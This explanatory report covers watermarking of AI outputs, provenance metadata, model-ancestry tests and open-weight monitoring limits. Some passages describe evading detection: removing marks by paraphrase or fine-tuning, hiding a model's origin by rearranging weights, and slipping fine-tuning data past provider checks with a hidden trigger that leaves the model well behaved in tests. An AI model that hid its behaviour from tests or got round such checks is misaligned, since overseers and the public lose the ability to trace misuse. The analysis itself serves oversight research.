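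A bonus of 2, which the team used in some of its tests, multiplies a favoured token's odds by about 7.4. If the model was equally likely to write "pain" or "discomfort", and only "pain" is favoured, the chance of "pain" rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% chance after "Barack", it will still write "Obama" more than 99% of the time when that token is disfavoured. This keeps the text readable, but it also means that predictable text, such as a famous quotation or a line of standard computer code, carries almost no mark.

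The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It repeats the splits, counts the favoured tokens and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number of favoured ones and γ is the share that would be favoured by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured tokens. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance surplus or shortfall.

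In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, a writer who doesn't know the key should use about 100 favoured tokens. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 divided by the square root of 50, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

A false-match rate of about 11 in a million is low enough for a teacher checking 30 essays, but a developer that scanned a billion unmarked texts would get about 11,000 false matches. If it required at least 143 favoured tokens out of 200, it would expect roughly one false match in the billion. Many marked texts would still be detected, since those in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test had 159.5 favoured tokens on average. With the threshold at z = 4, the detector in that test caught 98.4% of about 500 marked texts. Most of those it missed had predictable wording, including some passages that the model had memorised from human writing.

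The formula is an approximation. An exact calculation for the 200-token example gives about 1 in 75,000, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that real false-positive rates are higher than z-scores predict. Repetition can raise the rate further. If "Obama" happens to be favoured after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the name 40 times gets 40 favoured tokens from one random split. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

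Light editing does little damage to the watermark in a long text. If a text consisted of 1,000 tokens, all favoured by the watermark, an editor who knew the key and changed 200 of them in the most damaging way would still leave a z-score of 6.3. A full paraphrase or translation replaces far more of the wording and can make the watermark undetectable.

### SynthID-Text and textGrain

Google's SynthID-Text, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), replaces the bonus with a knockout tournament. In a small version with three rounds, the program draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. It pairs the candidates and uses the key and the previous four tokens to give each one a score of 0 or 1. The higher score in each pair wins, with ties settled at random. The winners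 get new scores in each later round, and the last one left becomes the next token. The detector recalculates the scores and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

The team usually used 30 rounds. Averaged over all possible random scores, each token wins exactly as often as the model would otherwise have picked it, whereas a fixed bonus always changes the model's original probabilities. The method makes answers to the same prompt a little less varied.

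Google tested SynthID-Text on nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot. Users' feedback showed no statistically significant drop in quality, according to *Watermarking* (2026), and Google went on to watermark Gemini's text. The test didn't measure how often a detector would recognise an answer that somebody had shortened, mixed with their own writing and posted online. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, reports that one of SynthID-Text's detectors, which learns from examples, performed much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

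OpenAI waited longer to watermark its text. In a 2023 survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't (Willison 2024, quoting press coverage of internal documents). EU law has since reduced that disadvantage by requiring rivals to mark their text too. OpenAI now uses its own method, textGrain, to watermark text that ChatGPT writes in the EU. API customers anywhere can turn the watermarks on, but they are off by default.

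OpenAI tested textGrain on 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. The detector recognised 69.0% of the marked texts in Spanish but only 42.2% in Romanian. OpenAI could raise the rates in the weaker languages by strengthening the mark. At that threshold, a billion unmarked texts would still produce 10 million false matches, so a single match is weak evidence unless the score is far above the threshold.

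These rates are much lower than the 98.4% from 2023. The tests differ in too many ways to say exactly why, but one likely reason is that newer models' output is less random. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, so any watermark has fewer choices to influence.

Short answers are a problem for every method. The EU's code of practice on marking exempts outputs under 200 tokens (about 150 English words) and snippets of code. The hospital's triage tool might answer "Urgent: see within ten minutes", which is far too short to carry a detectable mark.

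### Images and signed files

An image has more room for a watermark than text does, because a program can slightly change thousands of pixels without anyone noticing. Google's SynthID marks images this way, and the mark can survive a screenshot or a light crop. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*, and now uses it for audio too.

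OpenAI's images also carry signed metadata that follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The metadata can record which tool made or edited a file, and when. The tool uses a private key to sign this record and a digital fingerprint of the file. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has altered the record or the image. C2PA metadata can give much more detail than a watermark, with almost no risk of a chance match. But a screenshot doesn't include the metadata, and some websites remove it.

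*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested OpenAI's checker on 200 images that people had made with GPT-Image-2 and posted on X, and on 200 real photographs. The checker found no C2PA metadata, because X removes it from uploads. It found the SynthID watermark in 36 of the AI images (18%) and in none of the real photographs. Many of the AI images dated from before OpenAI had finished introducing the watermark, so the 18% doesn't measure how often the watermark survives. The first marked images appeared on April 25, 2026.

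Anyone can use OpenAI's checker for images, audio and PDFs. The text detector is open only to approved institutions that study how well watermarks work, so a newspaper editor can't use it to check a suspicious article. A public text detector would help the editor, but it would also let a forger test drafts until one passed.

Whether an output is marked also depends on how the user reaches the model. OpenAI's marks on outputs that come through Microsoft's Azure cloud vary by model and type of content, and OpenAI is still trying to extend them to other clouds. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025), an update to the International AI Safety Report, called the use of such techniques inconsistent. The EU code should make it more consistent, since OpenAI and several other major developers have signed it.

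### Matching against stored outputs

A developer can trace text without watermarking it if it stores everything its model writes and searches those records for similar text. This method can find lightly edited copies, and it works on text too predictable to watermark. If the records show which customer received each output, a match also identifies the account.

Dathathri and colleagues object that this requires access to all of a model's interactions, which puts privacy at risk. It also conflicts with the retention periods that developers promise. If the provider deletes API text after 30 days, it can't match an article that appears two months later, and under zero data retention it normally has nothing to compare. A short or common text is also hard to trace, because thousands of customers may have received nearly the same polite refusal letter.

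Investigators who already suspect an account can instead start with its outputs and search for them online. OpenAI did this with the Iranian operation, taking articles from its logs and finding them on news sites.

### What a match tells the developer

A watermark match is evidence that the developer's model processed an item, but the model may not have created it. If a photographer asks ChatGPT to brighten a real picture of a protest, the result may carry OpenAI's mark, and someone trying to discredit the picture could point to the mark as proof that it is fake. OpenAI warns that its signals don't show how much of an item its tools generated, who made it or why. The signals contain no information about the user, the organisation or the prompt.

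| Method | What commonly defeats it | Can it lead to an account? |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Rewriting, translation, short or predictable text | Only if the mark holds an account code |
| Image or audio watermark | Heavy cropping, compression or other editing | Only if the mark holds an account code |
| Signed metadata | Screenshots, and websites that remove it | Only if it holds an identifier that the developer can look up |
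| Matching against stored outputs | Deletion, zero retention, heavy rewriting | Yes, if the store links outputs to accounts |

A developer could put an account code in the watermark, but identifying the account takes much more evidence than showing that the model produced the text. Suppose the developer gave each of a billion accounts its own key and tested a 200-token text against every key. With the threshold at 130 favoured tokens, about 11,000 accounts would match by chance. The developer would need a longer text or a stronger watermark to pick out one account, and that account might belong to a reseller or to an application with 100,000 users. The developer would also have built a way to identify anonymous writers, including dissidents, from anything they publish with the model's help.

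A developer learns even less from a search that finds no mark. The text or image may come from another company's model or from an older version that didn't add marks, or someone may have rewritten it. Articles that people wrote themselves, like many of Dark Clark's, also carry no mark.

The biggest limit of watermarks is that somebody has to find the item and run the detector on it, which is unlikely for a private email or a note in a hospital's records. A developer therefore can't use watermarks to count how often people use its model, because the items that reach a detector are mostly public ones that already looked suspicious. If the developer finds the same watermarked picture on 300 websites, it learns something about how far the picture has spread, but not whether anyone believed it.

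### Marks in open-weight models

SynthID-Text and textGrain both work during sampling, outside the model's weights. The developer of a closed model runs the sampler or has a host run it, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model chooses their own sampler and can leave the watermark out. Many will leave it out unintentionally because their software doesn't include it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list the lack of enforceable labels among the risks of open release in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They wrote it jointly for the research organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, which itself releases open-weight models.

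To get around this, a developer can change the weights so that the model favours certain tokens whatever sampler the user picks. One method is a form of distillation. An ordinary watermarking program adjusts the original model's probabilities, and a copy of the model trains on the adjusted probabilities until it produces similar ones by itself. (Other marks help to show where a model came from, not where a text did.)

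Editing the weights directly takes less computation. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into token scores. Its detector compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the original. The developer has to keep the original weights secret, because anyone with both versions could work out the mark, so the method can't protect a model that is already public. It also can't give a figure like "1 in 90,000" that holds for all text, because the normal score for unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it.

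The harder problem is that people often alter open-weight models. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five kinds of mark in Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, survived changes that users commonly make. Nearly all the marks survived quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and most survived pruning, which sets some weights to zero.

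Fine-tuning did much more damage. Before it, the detectors recognised between 81% and 99% of marked texts, depending on the method. After 500 steps (small updates to the weights) of training all the weights on ordinary web text, the detectors recognised between 9% and 48%. At the threshold used in this test, they wrongly flagged 5% of unmarked texts, so the mark detected least often had practically disappeared. The training was not an attempt to remove the marks, so a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could destroy a mark without knowing it was there.

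In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a newer Llama model. Fine-tuning watermarked models on mathematics or German reduced detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to 28–40% on other text. Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, also weakened the watermarks. The team got better results by simulating a merge at every step of training the watermark into the model. With one common way of merging, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points.

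Other recent methods last longer. *OpenMarkX* (2025) still recognised 37% of marked texts after 1,500 fine-tuning steps, against 23% for the best older method in its comparison. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks (experts) and use only a few of them for each token. They trained a bias towards certain tokens into a few secret experts, and could still detect 60% to 66% of marked texts after 1,000 fine-tuning steps.

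| Test | What happened to the marked model | Marked texts still detected | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 500 steps on web text, all weights | 9% to 48% | 5% |
| *OpenMarkX* | 1,500 fine-tuning steps | 37% | 5% |
| Scharff and colleagues | Fine-tuning on maths or German | 15% to 25% on that subject, 28% to 40% elsewhere | 1% |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | 1,000 fine-tuning steps | 60% to 66% | 1% |
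| Bakshi and colleagues | Fine-tuning to follow instructions (Llama 2 7B) | 100% on news-style text, 70% on answers to instructions | 1% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the teams used different models, training data and amounts of fine-tuning. The last row shows how much the choice of test matters. Bakshi and colleagues' mark seemed untouched when the fine-tuned model continued news articles, but much weaker in the kind of answer that people would fine-tune the model to give.

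Developers seem not to have adopted these methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the technical reports on ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and on several image and video generators. None of the reports mentioned a technique for tracing the model or its outputs. The ten families included OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 3, although both companies mark the outputs of their closed models. A developer might use a mark without reporting it, but then nobody else could use the mark to check a text.

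The developer of an open-weight model would learn less from a mark than the developer of a closed one, even if the mark survived every change. Everyone who downloads the model normally gets the same weights with the same mark, and the developer has no log to search for the text.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video to mark its outputs in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that they're artificial. The marks have to be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty started on August 2, 2026 for new systems, and an amendment adopted that year gave systems already on the market until December 2. The duty doesn't apply to tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. Fines for breaking the rule can reach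 €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Free and open-source systems must also comply. But the duty falls on the provider of the finished system, so a firm that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model has to mark the chatbot's text even if the model came without a watermark.

Regulators will need a way to tell whether a provider's marks work. *Watermarking* proposes audits that set separate limits for two kinds of error, wrongly attributing an item to the provider and wrongly ruling the provider out as its source. A single accuracy figure could hide the fact that a detector rarely makes the first error but misses half of the marked texts.

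California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. It applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment set its start date at August 2, 2026. Providers must offer a free public detection tool and place a hidden disclosure in each item their systems generate. Where technically feasible, the disclosure must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier.

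The identifier could lead to a user if the provider recorded which account received it. The Act doesn't require such a record, and it forbids the public tool from revealing personal information. If a provider learns that a company with a licence for its system has disabled the disclosures, the Act requires it to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

From January 1, 2027, large online platforms will have to look for standard provenance data and tell users about it, and they may not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible. That should preserve more of the C2PA metadata that X now deletes. Also from that date, websites that host models for download may not knowingly offer a generative system that leaves out the required disclosures. These sites can check a model when someone uploads it, but they can't check what people do with the copies they download.

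## Can a modified copy of a model be traced back to its original?

People often modify an AI model before they use it. They may fine-tune it on their own examples, compress it to run on a cheaper computer, or merge it with another model. The result is called a derivative. A developer that does the fine-tuning on its own servers has a full record of where the derivative came from. If somebody makes the derivative elsewhere, the developer has to work out its origin from the finished model.

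### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Suppose the triage firm wants a model that ranks patients the way its most experienced nurses do. It collects 500 old cases, labels each with the right level of urgency, and uploads the file. The developer trains a private version of its model on the file and runs that version for the firm. The developer can probably learn more about the firm's purpose from the file than from any single prompt, because the file contains 500 examples of what the firm wants the model to do. The private version also has its own name in the logs, so the developer can count its requests separately.

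Providers check the training file first. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that OpenAI's moderation system blocked a file after the company's public moderation tool had flagged none of its examples. OpenAI presumably checks training files in some other way as well. Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning on its cloud, also stops a job if it finds harmful content above a set severity.

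The providers then test the trained model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harm, including threats, propaganda and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft runs a similar test before a customer can deploy a model.

A careful attacker may get past both checks. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that the training data can look harmless, and that the model may behave well in tests until a prompt contains a trigger that only the attacker knows. The provider runs the model, so it might still catch the misuse in the model's traffic.

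OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it shut out existing customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice that a customer quotes in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models that customers have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they were trained from.

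Microsoft announced that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two older OpenAI models. Customers who move to Microsoft upload their training files to it. Others may switch to an open-weight model and train it on their own machines, where no developer sees the files.

### Models with no recorded parent

Hugging Face, a website where people publish AI models, held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Publishers can name the model they started from, but they don't have to, and the site doesn't verify what they write. More than 60% of the models have no documented parent model, according to a study by Horwitz and colleagues cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

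Many publishers probably leave the field blank, but some have hidden or misdescribed a model's origins. In June 2024, outsiders showed that a project called Llama3-V had copied much of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that such investigations have depended on someone with the right skills happening to spend a weekend on them. Their tool, modelDNA, is meant to let anyone run the comparison.

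### Comparing weights

The most direct way to test whether one model is a modified copy of another is to compare their weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a modified copy's weights still resemble the original's. Models that different teams train from scratch start from different random weights, so their trained weights have almost nothing in common, even if the models give similar answers.

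A common measure of the resemblance is the cosine. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the weights of one model, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the weights in the same positions in the other, then

cosine = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the two lists are identical or differ only in scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a heavily compressed copy of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, with its original and got 0.998. The copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

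A model of this size takes up about 15 gigabytes, but modelDNA downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of it. It chooses which positions to sample based on each layer's role, number and size, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. Besides the cosine, it compares how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, some small lists of scaling factors and offsets, and the layers' singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.

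Comparing singular values helps when somebody is trying to hide a model's origin. They can shuffle the units inside the network and adjust the connections so that the model still gives exactly the same answers. This defeats the other three comparisons, because the weights no longer line up with the original's, but it leaves the singular values unchanged. Somebody with the resources to retrain much of the model could probably defeat all four comparisons.

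Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 models whose publishers had documented their parents, with eight possible parents to choose from. They scored 13 of the 15, and the tool named the right parent for all 13. None of 107 wrong pairings reached the 0.90 threshold for reporting a match. The highest scored 0.66, while the lowest correct pairing scored 0.94. This is a good result, but the test was small. Even if the 107 pairings were independent, a tool that falsely matched nearly 3% of wrong pairings would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no errors on them.

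The tool made several mistakes or failed to reach a verdict:

| Model | What its makers had done | modelDNA's result |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B | Expanded a model from 32 to 48 layers | No match |
| A copy in the GPTQ format | Packed the weights into 4-bit numbers | No verdict, though the true parent ranked first |
| Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b | Fine-tuned Llama 2 very lightly | Right parent, but classed as a compressed copy |
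| AlphaMonarch-7B | Built on a merge of Mistral derivatives | Right family, but not recognised as a merge |

Bin Adil and Aamir left the first two models out of the score because they already expected the tool to fail on them.

A second part of modelDNA can sometimes recover which models were merged and in what proportions. Most merging methods take roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights, so the sampled weights of the merged model are roughly the same average of the parents' samples. The tool finds the proportions that best fit these samples. For a model called Monarch-7B, whose maker had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it needs a list of possible parents, and if the true ones aren't on the list, it will assign the proportions to more distant relatives.

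### Why a false accusation is the worst error

In July 2025, an anonymous group accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had measured how widely the attention weights varied in each layer of both models, and the two patterns had a correlation of 0.927. That figure is informative only when compared with the correlations for unrelated models, which usually fell between about 0.3 and 0.7. The comparison was evidence of a strong resemblance, but it didn't prove how Huawei had trained the model. Huawei denied the accusation, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web.

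If a test misses a copy, the developer knows as much as before, but a false match can lead to a company being wrongly accused of theft, losing customers and being sued. The company may also have to reveal its training records to prove its innocence. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore set a high threshold for declaring a match and let the tool return no verdict in doubtful cases, although it then misses more real copies. The tool reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model.

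### Comparing answers

If a company offers a model only through an API, an outsider can't compare its weights with the original's but can compare its outputs. One simple test is to prompt both models with the beginnings of many sentences and count how often they continue with the same token. A modified copy should match the original more often than an unrelated model does.

Suppose the developer tries 1,000 prompts. The suspect agrees with the original 520 times, and an unrelated model, the control, agrees with it 430 times. A two-proportion test measures whether chance could explain the gap:

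z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ is 0.52, p₂ is 0.43, p is their average (0.475) and n is 1,000. The gap is 0.09 and the bottom of the fraction is about 0.0223, so z is about 4.0. If the suspect and the control really had the same rate of agreement, a gap this large in the suspect's favour would appear about once in 36,000 tests. (Both models answered the same prompts, so a test that compares them prompt by prompt would be more exact, but it needs more than the two totals.)

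The z-score shows that the suspect resembles the original more than this particular control does. The control might be a French model trained mostly on novels, while the original and the suspect were both trained on English websites and computer code. The suspect could then agree with the original 520 times without being derived from it. A better control would be a model that another team had trained separately on similar data. It might agree with the original 515 times, which would shrink the gap to five prompts and z to about 0.2, and that is no evidence of descent. More prompts wouldn't fix a bad control. With 100,000 prompts and the same agreement rates, z against the French model would rise to about 40 whether or not the suspect was a derivative.

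In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show how much shared training data can matter. They gave 32 open-weight models 250 prompts that test knowledge and listed the 20 tokens that each model ranked highest near the end of its calculation. For each pair of models, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one.

| Relationship | Pairs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
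| Trained separately on the same data | 3 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

Models that shared data but no weights were at least as similar as parents and children. The three children in the table had changed a great deal because DeepSeek had trained them on long reasoning texts from its R1 model. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, a more ordinary derivative, had an overlap of 0.81 with its base. So a very high score can still suggest that one model was derived from the other, but a middling score may only reflect shared training data.

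### Looking for shared mistakes

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model is a modified copy by checking whether it repeats the original's mistakes, since unrelated models can agree on correct answers. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the method selects 40 for which the original chooses the same wrong answer in most orderings of the options and an unrelated model rarely chooses that answer. The tester then asks the suspect each question with the options in four different orders and counts how often it gives the original's wrong answer. The tester needs full access to the original to choose the questions, but only text answers from the suspect.

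Selecting the questions greatly widens the gap between a derivative and an unrelated model. On 40 random questions, a derivative of Qwen2.5-7B matched the original on 32 and an unrelated model matched it on 21. On the selected questions, the derivative matched on 39 and the unrelated model on 10.

The main test used 56 public models in seven families and compared 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched no more than 1% of the unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues set that threshold on the same pairs they were scoring, so the results might be somewhat worse on new models. In a second test, with 1,260 pairs, they changed how the suspect models ran, for example by telling a model to play Stephen Hawking or adding search results to its prompts. Stemma identified 93.5% of the related pairs at the same rate of false matches.

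The simpler test from the worked example was much more fragile. A common summary of such tests is the AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When every model received plain text, the simple test had an AUC of 0.988, slightly better than Stemma's. It fell to 0.556 when some models received the prompts in their normal chat format, which a developer testing a commercial chatbot usually can't turn off.

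Another method gave very different results when different researchers tested it. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build prompts for which the original is slightly more likely to produce one word than another, and check whether the same is true of the suspected copy. They tested the method on about 700 fine-tuned or compressed models from five families. Using only text answers, they identified between 81% and 98% of the derivatives, depending on the family and the type of change, and wrongly matched at most 1.5% of other models. Most of the derivatives they missed had become much worse at general tasks.

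But when Zhang and colleagues ran a reduced version of this method on their own models, its AUC was only 0.516. They used 100 prompts instead of about 300 and less computation on each, because the full version would have taken more than 240 days on one graphics processor. The chat format probably also caused some of the gap. A developer should test a method on models similar to the suspected copy before relying on its published accuracy.

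Zhang and colleagues did not test Stemma against an opponent who knows where its questions come from. The source is a public set of exam questions, so a company could train its model to answer them differently. Choosing the questions from a private collection would make that harder.

### Many suspects and many possible parents

The base-rate problem arises again when a developer tests many models. If 1,000 of 100,000 public models were secretly derived from the developer's model, a test as accurate as Stemma, with a 1% rate of false matches, would flag about 880 of them along with 990 unrelated models. The chance of a false match also rises when a tester compares one model with many possible parents. With 50 unrelated candidates and a 1% chance of a false match for each, the chance of at least one false match is about 40%, if the errors are independent.

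In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test all the candidates together. Their procedure measures how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's on every prompt. It then shuffles those distances among the candidates 1,000 times to find out how close the closest candidate would get by chance. If the actual closest candidate is significantly closer than that, the procedure adds it to the list of likely parents and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate is significantly closer than chance would explain.

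The test of this method covered 455 models from Hugging Face with up to 3 billion parameters and used 100,000 prompts. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. Methods that judged each pair separately produced more false matches as the number of candidates grew.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the list will contain every true parent with at least the chosen probability, such as 95%. The proof doesn't put the same limit on how often the list wrongly includes a model, which is the error that could lead to a lawsuit. The team's experiments suggest that this error is rare, but they drew the non-parent candidates at random. A model from the same family as the true parent would be harder to rule out, and if the list omits the true parent, a tester may find such a relative at the top.

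### Planted fingerprints

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting a fingerprint before release. For example, it could train the model to answer a meaningless secret question with eight particular words. If a suspect model gives the same eight words, training on the same web pages can't plausibly explain the match, and the developer doesn't need a perfect control. Bengio and colleagues also describe patterns that developers can embed in a model's weights, which a tester could check only with access to the weights.

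Fingerprinting only works if the developer marks the model before release because, as Hu and colleagues point out, nobody can add a fingerprint to copies that people have already downloaded. They also note that planting one may make the model slightly worse. A fingerprint is also hard to reuse. Once the developer reveals the secret question in a dispute, anyone can block it, or train another model to give the same answer and make that model look like a copy. Few developers seem to be planting fingerprints, judging by the technical reports that Casper and colleagues reviewed.

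| Test | Access to the suspect | Usually survives | Can fail after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | The weights | Fine-tuning, further training, merging, most compression | Added layers, deliberate rearrangement together with retraining |
| Comparing answers | Text answers, sometimes token probabilities | Fine-tuning, compression, and changed instructions if the test is well designed | A different prompt format, severe loss of quality, training against the test |
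| Looking for a planted answer | Text answers | Compression and light fine-tuning, if the developer planted it well | Training that overwrites the answer, a filter that blocks the question |

### Families of image models

A tester may be able to trace an image model from pictures already made with it, without having its weights or being able to prompt it. In *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, a study from November, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to identify a model's family this way. They run a set of 16 pictures through a program trained to tell AI images from real ones, average the program's internal measurements, and look for the known base model with the closest average. The method relies on traces that a model leaves naturally, so no one has to add a watermark.

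The method worked well on lightly modified models and merges, tracing 551 of 576 sets of pictures to the right base. It traced only 1 of 360 sets from models heavily fine-tuned towards a style such as anime. Comparing each of 25 relatives directly with the known bases gave an AUC of 0.92 for recognising the right family, so some traces of the original remain even when another base looks closer.

Much of the evidence linking a copy to its original can come from one replaceable part. In Stable Diffusion, a component called the decoder turns the model's internal result into pixels. When Chen and colleagues replaced version 1.5's decoder with the one from version 2.1, the method attributed all 24 sets of pictures to version 2.1. A developer may also change the decoder with no intent to deceive. Openjourney, a fine-tuned version of 1.5, comes with a different decoder, and the method recognised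 version 1.5 as its parent in every set only after the team restored the original decoder.

A website that compresses uploads changes the traces in the pictures, so the tester has to compress the comparison pictures in the same way. With unprocessed comparison pictures, the method wrongly attributed 35% of the sets from known models to an unknown one, compared with 2% when the processing matched.

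### Distillation

A distilled model inherits none of its teacher's weights. If a company trains its own model on text from Claude, comparing the two models' weights will find no match, however much the company's model learned from Claude. The lack of a match therefore doesn't rule out distillation.

A student model's weights often come from a model other than its teacher. DeepSeek made several small models by training versions of Qwen and Llama on text from R1, so they got their weights from Alibaba and Meta but much of their reasoning style from DeepSeek. The distilled models in Stemma's test are similar. Zhang and colleagues count the model that supplied the weights as the parent, so the 87.8% figure is no evidence that Stemma can recognise a teacher.

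Wu and colleagues tried to identify the base models of five of DeepSeek's distilled models by ranking 33 candidates for each. The true base ranked first for one model and second for the other four. In two of those four cases, the top-ranked candidate was another version of the same base. In a third, it was another of DeepSeek's distilled models, built on a different Qwen base. The two distilled models might look alike because they had the same teacher or because both came from the Qwen family, and the score can't show which.

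A test for distillation has to compare the suspect model with a particular teacher model. If the suspect resembles that teacher much more than suitable controls do, it probably learned from the teacher's text. But people often post chatbots' answers online, so a company's model could pick up another model's habits from ordinary web pages. A model that calls itself Claude may have learned to do so that way.

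The teacher's developer could strengthen the test by watermarking the teacher's outputs, because a student trained on enough watermarked text may reproduce the pattern. Even then, the pattern would show only that the student was trained on that text, without identifying who collected it. In the 2026 campaigns, Anthropic had to work out who had collected the text from its own records.

When a developer hosts the whole process, distillation is as easy to trace as any other fine-tuning. OpenAI, for example, explains to customers how to save a large model's answers and train a smaller OpenAI model on them. When customers do this, OpenAI has both the answers and the training file.

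### What ancestry leaves out

Suppose a developer establishes that a hospital's triage tool descends from its open-weight model. The developer can then check whether the tool's maker has followed the licence. If it later finds that the original model underestimates chest pain in women, it can warn the maker that the tool may have the same fault. But fine-tuning may have removed the fault or added a worse one, so somebody would still have to test the tool itself.

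The developer also has to find a modified model before testing it. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs it only for its own staff gives outsiders no weights to compare and no API to query. Developers could search harder for such models, but Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad tracking could put legitimate researchers and users under surveillance.

Ancestry shows what a model was made from, but not where it runs or what it does. One copy of the triage model could be sitting unused on an engineer's laptop while identical copies rank patients in 400 hospitals, and every test of ancestry would give the same result for all of them.

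## What can the developer of an open-weight model still observe?

Suppose the triage firm switches to an open-weight model. It downloads the weights from Hugging Face once, fine-tunes them and installs the result on servers in 400 hospitals. The model's developer sees one more download but receives no prompts or token counts, so it has to work out how people use the model from what others record or publish.

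### What counts as a download

A model on Hugging Face usually consists of many files, and developers often split a large model's weights across dozens of them. To avoid counting each file separately, Hugging Face counts requests for one kind of file per model, according to its *Models Download Stats*. This is normally config.json, a small settings file that most programs read before they load the weights. Hugging Face counts these requests on its own servers and gets no report from the user's computer.

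Every request for that file adds one to the download count, including HEAD requests, which ask for details about a file without fetching it. Software often sends a HEAD request to check that its copy is current. Hugging Face also counts every file in the GGUF format, which packs a whole compressed model into a single file, so someone who downloads all eight GGUF versions on a model's page adds eight downloads.

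The download count can also be too low. A publisher started the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* because the count for two models stayed at zero. According to one reply, the count leaves out downloads by programs that fetch the weights but never request the settings file.

These invented examples show how far the count can differ from the number of people a model serves:

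| What somebody does | Downloads counted | People served |
|---|---|---|
| A host fetches a model once and runs it for a popular app | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| A company's build system fetches the model for each of 1,000 automated tests | 1,000 | 0 |
| An engineer's program checks 30 times that its copy is current | 30 | 1 |
| A hobbyist copies a page with eight GGUF versions | 8 | 1 |
| A firm's own program fetches only the weights | 0 | Any number |

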